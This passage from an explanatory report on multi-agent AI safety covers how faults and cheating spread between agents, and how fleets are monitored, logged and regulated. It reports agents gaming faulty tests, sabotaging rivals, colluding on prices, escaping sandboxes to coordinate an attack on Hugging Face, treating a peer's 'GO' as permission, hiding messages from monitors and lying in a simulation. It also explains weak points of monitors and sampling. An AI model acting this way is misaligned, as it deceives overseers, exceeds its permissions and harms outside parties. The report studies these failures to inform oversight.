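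*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) put faulty agents into teams with different structures. Accuracy fell by 5.5 per cent in hierarchies, 10.5 per cent in teams of equals and 23.7 per cent in chains where each agent passed work to the next. The paper attributes the smaller drop in hierarchies to the agent at the top, which received several versions of each answer and could compare them.

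That protection depends on the agent doing the comparing. *Train Locally, Learn Together* (2026) describes a hierarchy in which analysts report to an agent that combines their answers. The researchers replaced one agent at a time with a copy of the model that lacked safety training, then sent the team a standard set of harmful requests. With the unsafe copy in the combining role, the share of requests that produced harmful output rose from 19.5 to 52.8 per cent. Putting it in an analyst's role had a much smaller effect. Even with the unsafe copy combining the answers, the team produced harmful output less often than the unsafe model working alone, which did so 73 per cent of the time.

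Messages can also get lost or damaged. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced such faults across more than 29,000 runs. Flat teams still completed 53.0 per cent of the affected tasks, compared with 3.2 per cent for hierarchies and 3.3 per cent for chains. Nearly all of this gap came from faults at the point where an agent hands its evidence to the one that checks it or makes the decision. In the flat teams, the evidence could also arrive by another path.

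Giving a hierarchy a second path to the evidence is therefore more important than abolishing it. An orchestrator that can look up the original evidence in a shared record should get much of the protection a flat team has, provided the fault hasn't damaged the record too. Using a better model helps much less. Switching models rescued at most 4.5 per cent of failed runs, while switching to a flat team rescued 19 to 27 per cent.

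About a fifth of the failures that Zhou and colleagues could fully trace gave no immediate warning. The share was 76 per cent when only part of a message arrived, because the remaining text still read like a complete message.

### How cheating spreads among peers

Agents that learn from one another's work can also learn to cheat from it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how agents come to exploit an automatic check instead of doing the task. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that any correct program would fail. The instructions forbade agents to get around the tests and told them to stop and explain if the task was impossible. A cheating agent might write a program that recognised the faulty test and returned the answer needed to pass it.

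Vaid ran 17 experiments, recording their designs and predictions in advance. They involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it played. Among agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty.

The cause was a single sentence in the team's instructions, which said that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When lone agents received this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the team instructions, only 4 of 68 agents with an empty record cheated.

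Then the cheating spread. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. One example was usually enough:

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so how the models rank may depend on the setting.

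Catching a cheating solution did not stop it from influencing other agents. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheating solutions, yet 34 per cent of the agents that then saw them also cheated. In another, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent after a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the cheating solution's acceptance. The cheating solution still showed the other agents a method that worked, while every honest solution failed the test.

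Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came early. When one of six teammates had cheated and the record showed no verdict, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After one warning in the team chat, 12 did, and after two warnings, 2 did. But once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent of agents still cheated after a warning.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the previous work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no submission carried a verdict. The share of agents cheating rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent in three rounds where the honest agents stayed silent, and reached 12 per cent where they posted warnings. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Some of this gap may come from problems that made cheating more likely everywhere, since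 agents were not randomly assigned cheating neighbours after the first round.

The habit of cheating was partly tied to the conversation in which an agent picked it up. On a new problem with an empty record, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of agents that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. In the networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. Replacing agents may therefore stop the spread more reliably than correcting them.

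About 80 per cent of the agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and every experiment used programming problems with a faulty test. The results are strong evidence that cheating can spread this way, but they don't show how often it does in ordinary work. They also count against the idea that central coordination is safe and peer coordination is unsafe. The agents copied one another, but a central automatic check had wrongly marked the cheating as "accepted".

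### Why identical agents fail together

Agents built on the same model tend to make the same choices because they differ only in their instructions, their surrounding software and what they have seen so far. Anthropic found this even in agents that could talk to each other. When it asked each agent in a group to create something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program, and agents with similar projects ran into similar failures.

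Correlation between agents' errors doesn't change the average number of failures, but it makes it much more likely that many agents will fail at once. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 1 per cent chance of mishandling a request. On average, ten will fail. If they fail independently, the number will nearly always be between 1 and 20. If they are perfect copies reacting to the same request, usually none will fail, but one time in 100 all 1,000 will.

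Most fleets lie somewhere in between. If *n* agents each fail with probability *p*, and any two have a correlation of *ρ*, the standard deviation of the number of failures is

√(*np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)).

For these 1,000 agents it is about 3 when *ρ* = 0 and about 32 when *ρ* = 0.1. Even this weak correlation makes the result about ten times as variable, and the effect grows with the number of agents.

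Shared errors also weaken checks. If three reviewers each independently miss one error in ten, all three will miss the same error one time in 1,000. Three identical reviewers may all miss it one time in ten. The Cooperative AI Foundation therefore recommends using a different model to monitor agents, ideally one from another model family.

In the trial where agents flooded a job queue, the similarity between agents made the problem worse. An agent that constantly asks for a place may get ahead if the others ask once a minute, but nobody gets ahead when they all ask constantly. In one run, the agents sent more than 20,000 requests for each accepted job.

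Markets face a similar risk. Reid and colleagues describe shopping agents that all switch to whichever energy company cuts its price. The sudden demand leads that company to raise its price, so the agents all move to the next one, and the cycle repeats. Each agent gets its household a good deal, but no company can plan its supply.

### Conflicting orders and matching prices

Agents can also do harm by following their instructions too faithfully. Anthropic gave three agents, all running the same model, access to a shared machine and told each one to rewrite the program there in a different language. The agents didn't know about one another at first. With every model tested, they soon treated one another's work as deliberate obstruction and began sabotaging it. Agents locked rivals out of their accounts, repeatedly shut down their programs and disguised harmful code as someone else's.

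How the conflict ended depended on the model. Anthropic ran the four-hour trial 120 times with each one. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one agent had locked out the others and then let them back in. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

Agents that agree to a truce may still fail the users who instructed them. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to settle their conflict with a speed contest between the programming languages. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the losing agents abandoned their users' instructions.

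An orchestrator that received all three orders could have spotted the contradiction before work began. Someone with the authority to choose between the orders would then have had to resolve it. That is easy to arrange if one company issued them all, but much harder if each came from a different company.

In a market, too little conflict between agents can be a problem. Anthropic had three to eight agents set their own selling prices. All paid the same wholesale price and were told to maximise their own profit. In theory, sellers like these should undercut one another until the price is close to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no direct channel, they still matched prices to the penny by watching a public list.

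An example shows why a public list can be enough. Suppose three sellers each pay 10 euros for an item and charge 15, and 90 customers divide equally among them. Each seller earns 150 euros a round. A seller that cuts its price to 14.90 takes every customer and earns 441 euros that round. But if its rivals see the cut and sell at cost for the next two rounds, it earns nothing in those rounds, and its total over the three is 441 euros instead of the 450 it would have earned by keeping its price at 15.

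Banning private messages therefore won't reliably prevent collusion. The market's operator could publish prices less often, so that an agent that cut its price would profit for longer before rivals responded, but customers need to see prices too. Similarity doesn't always help agents cooperate. In another of Anthropic's games, each agent could gain by betraying the others, but all of them lost if everyone did. They settled on the same strategy, betrayed one another at the same moment and ended up worse off.

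### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart worked together to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents' cybersecurity skills at the time. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran in separate sandboxes without internet access, but they could all reach one internal service for installing software. They found a way to leave messages there, and later a way onto the internet.

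Investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack.

The trouble began with 198 of the test's 898 tasks, which no OpenAI model had ever solved and which may have been impossible. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents soon found a way to produce the required answers by cheating, but they concluded from a published paper about the test that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers. OpenAI's version made no such check. Hundreds of agents nevertheless spent days trying to defeat it, and they attacked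 Hugging Face mainly to learn more about it.

The agents began as equals, and OpenAI had not appointed an orchestrator, so nobody was watching one. But some agents soon became leaders. One sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and others passed its assignments on. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work that came originally from this agent.

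Approval spread from agent to agent as well. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it doubted it was allowed to touch an outside company's systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. Other agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data, but their objections didn't stop the group. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined in.

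Peer influence may explain less of this than the figure suggests. The Cooperative AI Foundation points out that agents mostly found the board when they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they were probably easier to persuade than a typical agent. The investigation was also limited because OpenAI chose the period it covered, and METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

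OpenAI normally uses AI monitors to read the reasoning of many of its agents, but they did not run on this test. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, OpenAI had turned monitoring off deliberately. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, although it has since improved them using what it learned from the incident.

Other warnings did reach staff. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, set out the sequence:

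| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An OpenAI team notices agents posting messages and reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5–7 July | Staff respond to a break-in on the internal service, then resume testing |
| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |
| 23 July | OpenAI shuts down the research models |
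| 29 July | OpenAI finds and stops one last copy |

When staff rebuilt the internal service in early July, they wiped the message board without understanding its importance. Agents had a new one running by 8 July.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that calling the agents "rogue" hides ordinary management failures, and that no evidence shows the agents were beyond control. The 64 days between the first warning and the final shutdown support this, as does OpenAI's later finding that the instructions and software used in its commercial products could reduce agents' tendency to attack outside the test's limits more than 100-fold. But management failures mostly explain why the activity continued, not why agents with separate tasks started working together. OpenAI traces that to training in which agents learned to delegate through an official tool and, in rare cases, earned rewards for cooperating through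 unofficial channels.

Agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 did the same thing as OpenAI's agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation reports that the UK's AI Security Institute caught them coordinating across separate tests through public code repositories and using accounts that other agents had created.

### Why safe agents can form an unsafe group

A group of agents is often unsafe even when each agent is safe on its own. Suppose a cable under the street can supply 500 kilowatts, and 100 agents each switch on a 7-kilowatt charger at one in the morning, when electricity is cheapest. Every charger is within its own limit, but together they draw 700 kilowatts. Testing each agent separately, however thoroughly, would not reveal the problem.

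The Cooperative AI Foundation cites research showing that a group of agents can fail to accept correction even when each agent in it does. This could happen with a shared task list. When an agent is told to stop, it stops at once, but its unfinished task goes back on the list and another agent claims it. The work continues even though every agent has obeyed its orders.

Groups of agents can also make the wrong choice when their members together have the facts to make the right one. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four had favoured the wrong option, and the facts that favoured the right one were split among them. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups using Mythos 5 did so about 85 per cent of the time, and groups using the other models only 17 to 36 per cent. When groups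 chose wrongly, agents either didn't mention what they alone knew or gave way to the apparent consensus.

Developers therefore need to test agents in groups, but training agents to behave well in groups can backfire. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, after Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, Claude began lying, forming cartels and refusing refunds in a simulated competition between vending-machine businesses. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8.

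### Stopping a fleet

A circuit breaker pauses activity automatically when a measurement passes a set limit, as when a stock exchange halts trading after prices fall sharply. It is easiest to build where one organisation runs everything, because an orchestrator or gateway can count requests, detect that agents are all doing the same thing and cut them off together.

This is the strongest safety argument for a centre, but the Hugging Face incident shows that central authority doesn't ensure a quick stop. OpenAI had authority over every agent and still needed nine days after identifying them to find and stop the last copy of the model. It now expects staff to pause an activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. At the July message board's average rate, agents would exchange nearly 300 messages in that time. OpenAI is also building tools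 to halt every test of a given type at once and to end tests automatically if staff don't respond.

The stop switch also has to be out of the agents' reach. By 19 July, the agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) warns that a compromised orchestrator can influence many agents below it. It is therefore safer to separate the power to stop agents from the job of directing them, as Anthropic did with the gateway in its 1,000-agent proof.

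In a decentralized system, no single agent can misdirect all the others with an order, and a fault may stay local if the agents are different enough and have other sources of information. But a fault that does spread is hard to trace or stop. In *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise* (2026), one compromised robot gradually drew its whole team away from their assigned roles, and this was hard to detect from any one robot's behaviour.

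When several organisations share an environment, a company may be too late to stop even its own agent. Reid and colleagues describe a company that authorises its purchasing agent to spend 20,000 dollars, then corrects the limit to 10,000 during the negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. By the time the company notices, the seller may have shipped the goods.

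Two suggested safeguards are cooling-off periods before deals become final and shared monitoring that slows or pauses trading when too many agents act in unison. The marketplace's operator could run such monitoring if the participants agreed to it in advance. But a pause triggered by a false alarm at the charging company could leave a whole city's cars uncharged in the morning.

Nobody can install a shared circuit breaker on an open network, because they would have to measure activity across the whole network, identify the agents involved and be able to stop them wherever they ran. Each party can protect only its own part. Hugging Face cut the agents off from its systems on 13 July, but this did not stop their attack on OpenAI's. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse to serve a harmful agent, which stops the agent unless it can switch to another model. If the agent runs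 on a downloaded model, only whoever controls the machine can switch it off.

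## What the operator can see of the agents

To stop a harmful agent, someone first has to notice the harm and work out which agent is causing it. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues (2024) examine agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as tools for this. They use "visibility" to mean information about who uses agents, and where, why and how, so the share of traffic an operator can observe is one part of it.

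### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

Suppose household A's agent books ten chargers in one evening, although A has only one car. If every booking carries the same agent identifier, the charging companies can compare records and find that a single agent made all ten. The identifier may also reveal which company runs the agent and which household it serves, so the charging companies know whom to bill or block. An identifier that names only the model is much less useful, because thousands of agents may share it. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend a separate, lasting identifier for each running copy of a model.

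Real-time monitoring means checking an agent's actions while it is still working. The company that runs A's agent could set a limit of two bookings a night and have a program block the third. DailyAI's *Can we increase visibility into AI agents to make them safer?*, a summary of Chan's paper, says a monitor could also flag agents that copy themselves or exceed a spending limit. *Visibility into AI Agents*, a shorter account from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), adds that monitoring can reveal misbehaviour the user would have missed. A, for example, might not look at the bookings until the bill arrived.

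An activity log is a stored record of what an agent received and did. In this case, it might show that the first confirmation arrived late, and that the agent assumed the booking had failed and tried the next company, then repeated this eight more times. Without the log, everyone would know that A's agent had made ten bookings, but nobody could explain why or fix the fault.

In the 2025 paper *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and a different group of colleagues look beyond what one company can record and propose systems that many parties could share. One would tie an agent's identity to a person or company that is legally answerable for it. Others would certify an agent's properties, provide separate channels for agents' traffic, and offer ways to report incidents and undo an agent's actions. The charging companies could use such a shared system to cancel nine bookings at once.

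Standards for identifiers are still unsettled. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that the title's question kept coming up at the San Francisco meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Flanagan asks why anyone wants to identify agents. The purpose affects the identifier's design, since billing requires a link to someone who will pay, while limiting each agent to two bookings doesn't.

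### What gets into a log

Engineers usually store an agent's log as a trace, arranged like a tree. *Agent Observability*, from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), describes a common layout with an entry for the whole run at the top and entries below it for each call to the language model and each use of a tool. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software, defines names for these entries, but the names were still experimental in mid-2026. The Model Context Protocol, through which many agents reach their tools, has no built-in standard for tracing or logging, as Duraphe explains in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*. Two companies may therefore record the same exchange in ways that are hard to match up.

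*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends logging an agent's reasoning as well as its actions, including the plans it rejected. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) treats permissions separately from identity, because an agent's identity doesn't establish what it was allowed to do. If a purchasing agent's spending limit dropped from 20,000 to 10,000 dollars during a negotiation and the agent then spent more than the new limit, a log of names and payments would make the purchase look routine, and only a dated record of the limit would reveal the mistake.

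Much of this information comes from the agent's own software, which can miss some of what the agent does. *AgentSpy* (2026) gives the example of an agent that runs a small program to read the secret keys on a computer and upload them. The agent's log shows one command, but not which files the program read or which machines it contacted. The log is also reliable only if the agent cooperates. The AgentSpy tool instead runs the agent in an isolated environment and records its activity at the system level.

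Logs can also create risks. *Soei* (2026) examined 45 real sessions with coding agents and found that raw logs routinely contained credentials, which an intruder could use. Its prototype removes these secrets before storing anything. The paper also found that a limited history drops the longest sessions, which held half the evidence.

Whoever stores a log may be able to alter it. According to *Auditable Agents* (2026), ordinary monitoring tools do not prove that a log is intact. One remedy is a hash chain, in which each entry includes a short code computed from the entry before it. Anyone who changes an old entry has to recompute every later code to hide the change. The operator could do this unless it has already given a recent code to an outsider.

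### The view from one point

How much of this one party can collect depends on the arrangement:

| Arrangement | Best-placed party | What it normally sees | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | The orchestrator's operator | All instructions and results, and any reasons the agents give | Contacts that bypass the orchestrator |
| Market | The marketplace's operator | Bids, prices and who traded with whom | The reasons behind bids, and deals made elsewhere |
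| Peers | Each agent, for its own links | Messages to and from its neighbours | Conversations between other agents |

An orchestrator's operator sees everything only if the agents can communicate solely through the orchestrator. In July, OpenAI's agents found another way to communicate, through a service for installing software. A market's operator may see much more than bids if searches and negotiations also run through its servers, as they did in Microsoft's simulated marketplace. It may see less than the full bids if the auction hides part of them.

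The Singapore Consensus makes the operator of the orchestration layer responsible for keeping records consistent across agents and organisations. Agents that coordinate as peers may have no such operator, in which case an investigator has to collect logs from each owner. Suppose a faulty instruction passed through agents with six different owners, and each owner independently has a 90 per cent chance of having kept a usable log. The chance that all six did is 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent.

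*We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes a bank whose agents check new clients' identities and credit histories. Even if the bank is willing to pay to log every step, it can't get a complete record, because the data are spread among companies that don't share them.

### Central visibility under a peer protocol

A party that runs several peers sees more than its share of agents suggests. Suppose 1,000 peers talk equally with all others, which makes 499,500 conversations, and one party runs 100 of them. It misses only the conversations in which neither agent is its own. The other 900 agents have 900 × 899 / 2 = 404,550 conversations among themselves, so the party sees the remaining 94,950, or 19 per cent. For a party with *k* of *n* agents, the share is

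1 − (*n* − *k*)(*n* − *k* − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1)).

Now suppose one company provides the language model for 600 of the agents. The other 400 have 79,800 conversations among themselves, which leaves 419,700, or 84 per cent of the total, that pass through the provider's model. A conversation passes through the model even if the provider serves only one of the two agents, because that agent's model reads the incoming messages and writes the replies. Encrypting messages between the agents doesn't hide them from the provider, since each agent has to decrypt a message before its model can read it.

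If a second company serves the other 400 agents, it can see 64 per cent of conversations, and 48 per cent are visible to both companies. A party that serves only 293 of the 1,000 agents can see half of all conversations, so visibility can be centralized even when the protocol is decentralized.

These figures describe what a provider could see if it kept and read everything. Its contracts may forbid that, and an agent that runs a downloaded model on its owner's machine sends the provider nothing. The share of conversations a party sees also depends on which agents talk to each other. If all agents had equally many conversations but the first party's 100 agents talked only among themselves, that party would see 10 per cent of the conversations. It would see every conversation if each one included at least one of its agents. Someone who wanted to watch the network would try to place agents where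 the traffic is heaviest.

Chan and colleagues consider a similar situation, in which users run their own agents without a company deploying them. The suppliers of computing power and online services can still see some of what these agents do, and they could refuse to serve agents that lack identifiers or logs.

### What contacts reveal without content

The record of who contacts whom forms a graph, with a point for each agent and a line between any two that have exchanged messages. An observer can learn a lot from the graph and the times of the messages without reading any of them. Suppose one agent messages ten others within a second, and all ten reply about two hours later and then each get another message. The first agent is probably an orchestrator with ten workers, even if the designers call all the agents equals. If the ten stop sending whenever a certain agent contacts them, that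 agent may have the power to halt them. British analysts in the Second World War used similar reasoning to map German command networks from radio call signs and transmission times.

A graph also shows weak points, such as D in the line of households C–D–B–A, because C connects to the others only through D. An attacker who saw the graph could isolate C by disabling D's agent, and a manager could see where the building needed another link.

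Unexpected lines in a graph of the agents' contacts can be a warning. In OpenAI's July test, such a graph should have had no lines. But a record of network connections alone would have looked normal, except perhaps for how much data the agents were sending to a service meant for downloads.

Inferring contacts from timing is unreliable. In the sessions that *Soei* examined, a method based on timing detected only a quarter of the real collaboration. Some coordination also creates no direct link between agents in a contact graph. Sellers that match prices by watching a public list never contact one another, and agents that share a noticeboard are linked only to the board. The shape of a graph does not establish its purpose either, since a hundred agents writing to one could be workers sending results or attackers flooding a server.

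An observer also needs lasting identifiers to follow agents over time. If 100 agents get new names every day, a 30-day graph contains 3,000 points, each with no more than a day of history.

### Missing names and missing approvals

Researchers from universities, civil society and industry studied the four most widely used frameworks for building AI agents and found no agent identifiers that persisted over time and no record of which people had approved which tasks. Le Fil IA's *Il faut d'urgence surveiller en temps réel les actions des agents d'IA* (2026), a French summary of an opinion piece in MIT Technology Review, describes the study. The opinion piece compares the situation to a bank that gives a thousand employees access to customers' accounts but changes their badges every day and keeps no record of managers' approvals.

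Le Fil IA doesn't name the frameworks or describe the researchers' method, and companies can add their own records to a framework that lacks them. The finding is therefore better evidence about what developers get by default than about what every bank or hospital has. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, similarly found that the studies it reviewed recorded human interventions less often than agents' messages or memory.

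Missing approvals matter most when people share decisions with agents. Le Fil IA gives an example in which an agent recommends refusing a mortgage and an adviser confirms the refusal. A regulator investigating the refusal would need to know which agent recommended it and which adviser approved it. A trace that lists only prompts and tools would omit the adviser.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a record of an event becomes evidence for accountability only when it connects the event to a responsible person and to a procedure that can change the outcome. If the mortgage applicant can't see the log or appeal to anyone, a longer log doesn't help them, and it may collect more about staff and customers than the dispute requires. Reid and colleagues suggest assigning responsibility to particular roles in advance. Someone at the bank would then be answerable for the refusal even if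 investigators never found a single decisive mistake.

### Oversight at machine speed

A complete record is of little use in an emergency if nobody can read it in time. Kolt warns in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) that monitoring might not work for agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. In March 2026, according to Srikumar and Nguyen, an agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. An agent that acts once every five seconds would take 1,440 actions in that time.

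Companies therefore use AI monitors to watch agents as they work. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit, describes systems that flag unusual behaviour and either halt the agent or alert a person. Checking everything with a large model is expensive. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic's classifiers for policy violations once added 23 per cent to computing costs. Anthropic cut this to about 1 per cent by running a cheap check on all traffic and using the expensive one only on the small share that looked risky. The saving may be smaller for a monitor that has to follow a long series of actions, where each step can look harmless.

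The work that false alarms create is harder to reduce. Suppose a fleet takes a million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others will raise 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 will be real. If each alarm takes five minutes to review, reviewing them all would take about 105 people working eight hours a day.

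A second monitor with the same accuracy could recheck the flagged actions. If the two made mistakes independently, 81 true alarms and about 100 false ones would remain, which two people could review in a day. However, the two monitors together would miss 19 harmful actions instead of ten. Two monitors running on the same model would probably let far more false alarms through.

Operators can also save money by checking only a sample of agents' actions. Srikumar and Nguyen point to network security, where companies may log only one in 1,000 packets of data. Sampling works well for finding widespread problems but poorly for rare ones. If 1,000 agents each do the same harmful thing once, checking one action in 1,000 has a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one of them, compared with 0.1 per cent if only one agent does it. Srikumar and Nguyen therefore recommend watching high-stakes agents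 more closely than, say, agents that summarise meetings.

There is little public evidence on how reliably AI monitors work in large fleets. OpenAI estimated that its monitors would have caught the Hugging Face attack early, but this is weak evidence because OpenAI had already used that incident to improve them. Monitors that read agents' reasoning can detect a dangerous plan before an agent acts on it, though *AI Agent Observability in Finance* cautions that an agent's own explanation is weak evidence of what it did. Reid and colleagues describe agents that evade monitoring by hiding messages in ordinary text. Monitors that judge agents one at a time can also miss harm that is split among several agents, as in the GTG-1002 attack.

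Some critics would rather restrict agents in advance, with sandboxes and narrow permissions. Srikumar and Nguyen reply that restrictions alone work only for failures that somebody predicted. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, concludes that advance limits, live monitoring and later audits are all necessary and that each has weaknesses. It also counts control and timely intervention as parts of oversight, so an alert that arrives when nobody can stop the agent doesn't qualify as oversight.

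### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed general duty to keep logs, but the duty was not yet in force in late 2026. Article 12 requires "high-risk" AI systems to be able to record events automatically. Article 26(6) requires the organisations that deploy them to keep the logs for at least six months, as the security company Kovrr notes in its *OTel Report 2026* (2026). *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that legislators have delayed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

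Even then, these duties won't apply to many agents. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. The high-risk category covers safety components of certain regulated products, as well as systems for eight listed areas, such as education and the administration of justice. An agent that assesses people's credit would normally be high-risk, but one that bids for a charging slot probably wouldn't.

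For most high-risk systems, Article 12 states the purposes of the logs, such as identifying risks, but not what each entry must contain. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the logs must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The Act therefore requires the names of human checkers in one narrow case, and largely fails to fill the gap in the four frameworks elsewhere.

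The United States has no comparable federal law for agents in general. The FRONTIER Act, which would require independent verification of AI developers' safety, was still a proposal in September, according to *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026). Older rules for particular industries do apply to agents. Hospitals, for example, must be able to record and examine activity by staff or agents in systems that hold electronic patient data.

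Private standards go further than American law. Kovrr reports that ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires organisations that adopt it to keep event logs. Reid and colleagues note that AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires a log of the full chain of actions, including handovers between agents. A company may adopt such a standard because its customers or insurers insist on it. If the building's charging system kept its logs for six months, the European minimum for high-risk systems, it would hold about 180 nights of bids from each household.

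## What agents reveal about the people they serve

Six months of charging bids can show when a household is away and when it is short of money. The agent's other records reveal more, because the agent has to learn about the household before it can bid.

An ordinary charging app might record only that flat A used 40 kilowatt-hours between midnight and six. The resident's agent has to decide how much a charging slot is worth tonight, so it checks the calendar for tomorrow's journeys, the mail for the hospital's address and the bank balance for what the resident can afford. The resident may not notice how much the agent reads. Jeong, Pham and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Snitches Get Glitches* that people often let agents act without asking for permission each time.

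The agent also records its reasons in words. Someone studying the app's record would have to guess why A needed so much electricity, but the agent's log might contain the line "Scan at 8 a.m., sister driving home, charge fully whatever the price". That line reveals a medical appointment and includes information about A's sister, who has never used the agent. Investigators want this kind of explanation after an accident.

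Many agents also remember earlier tasks. If A's agent remembers past hospital visits, it can try to get a slot before A asks. But after half a year, that memory amounts to a medical diary, and anyone who copies it can read A's medical history without reconstructing it from hundreds of log entries.

### A month of bids

Bids are revealing even without reasons. Suppose A is away one night in ten and never bids then. When A is at home, its agent lets one night in five pass without a bid. After a single night with no bid, the chance that the flat is empty is

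0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 36 per cent.

After three nights in a row without a bid, the probability that A is away is 93 per cent. This assumes that A was either away or at home for all three nights, and that when A is at home, skipping one night doesn't make it more or less likely to skip another. A burglar would therefore learn far more from a stored record of bids than from tonight's bids alone.

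Bid amounts can reveal how pressed a household is for money. If C bids about 6 euros in the week after payday and 2 euros in the week before the next one, while driving just as far, C is probably running short by the end of the month. The auction rule rewards honest bids, which makes this inference more reliable than it would be if households had to bluff.

A coordinator also holds everyone's bids, and linking them produces false conclusions along with true ones. Suppose B and C skip the same six nights in a 30-night month. The manager might conclude that they are going away together, because the chance of this would be only 1 in 593,775 if each had picked its nights at random. But a district of 1,000 households that each skip six nights contains 499,500 pairs, so chance alone would produce nearly one such match a month on average. Real households also tend to go away at weekends and in school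 holidays, which would produce many more. B and C may never learn that the manager has drawn a conclusion about them.

### The cost of reading

Until recently, the cost of reading limited what anyone could do with such records. If an employer had 1,000 staff, each with an agent that wrote 10,000 words of logs a day, reading one day's logs at 250 words a minute would take 83 people a full working day. At $20 an hour, their wages would come to about $13,300. The same text is roughly 13.3 million tokens, which a language model priced at 10 cents per million tokens could read for $1.33.

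*The ethical problems of 'intelligence–AI'* (Bellaby, 2024) describes AI as a solution to the same bottleneck in intelligence agencies, which collect more than their analysts can process. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) applies the point to commercially available data. The US government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Much of the protection people had came from nobody having time to go through such records. Each record may be harmless on its own, but AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues that the law has not caught up with this.

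### Employers

Employers already watch their staff closely, mostly with ordinary software. *As workplace surveillance grows* (Bussewitz, 2026) reports that managers tracked the number and length of a pharmacist's appointments, then told her to spend less time with patients. It also reports that college administrators read a part-time professor's comments on students' personal essays. Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a non-profit that helps workers organise, told Bussewitz that AI lets employers build "dossiers" to punish workers or try to predict their behaviour. Negrón also said that the workers with the least power often face the most intrusive methods first.

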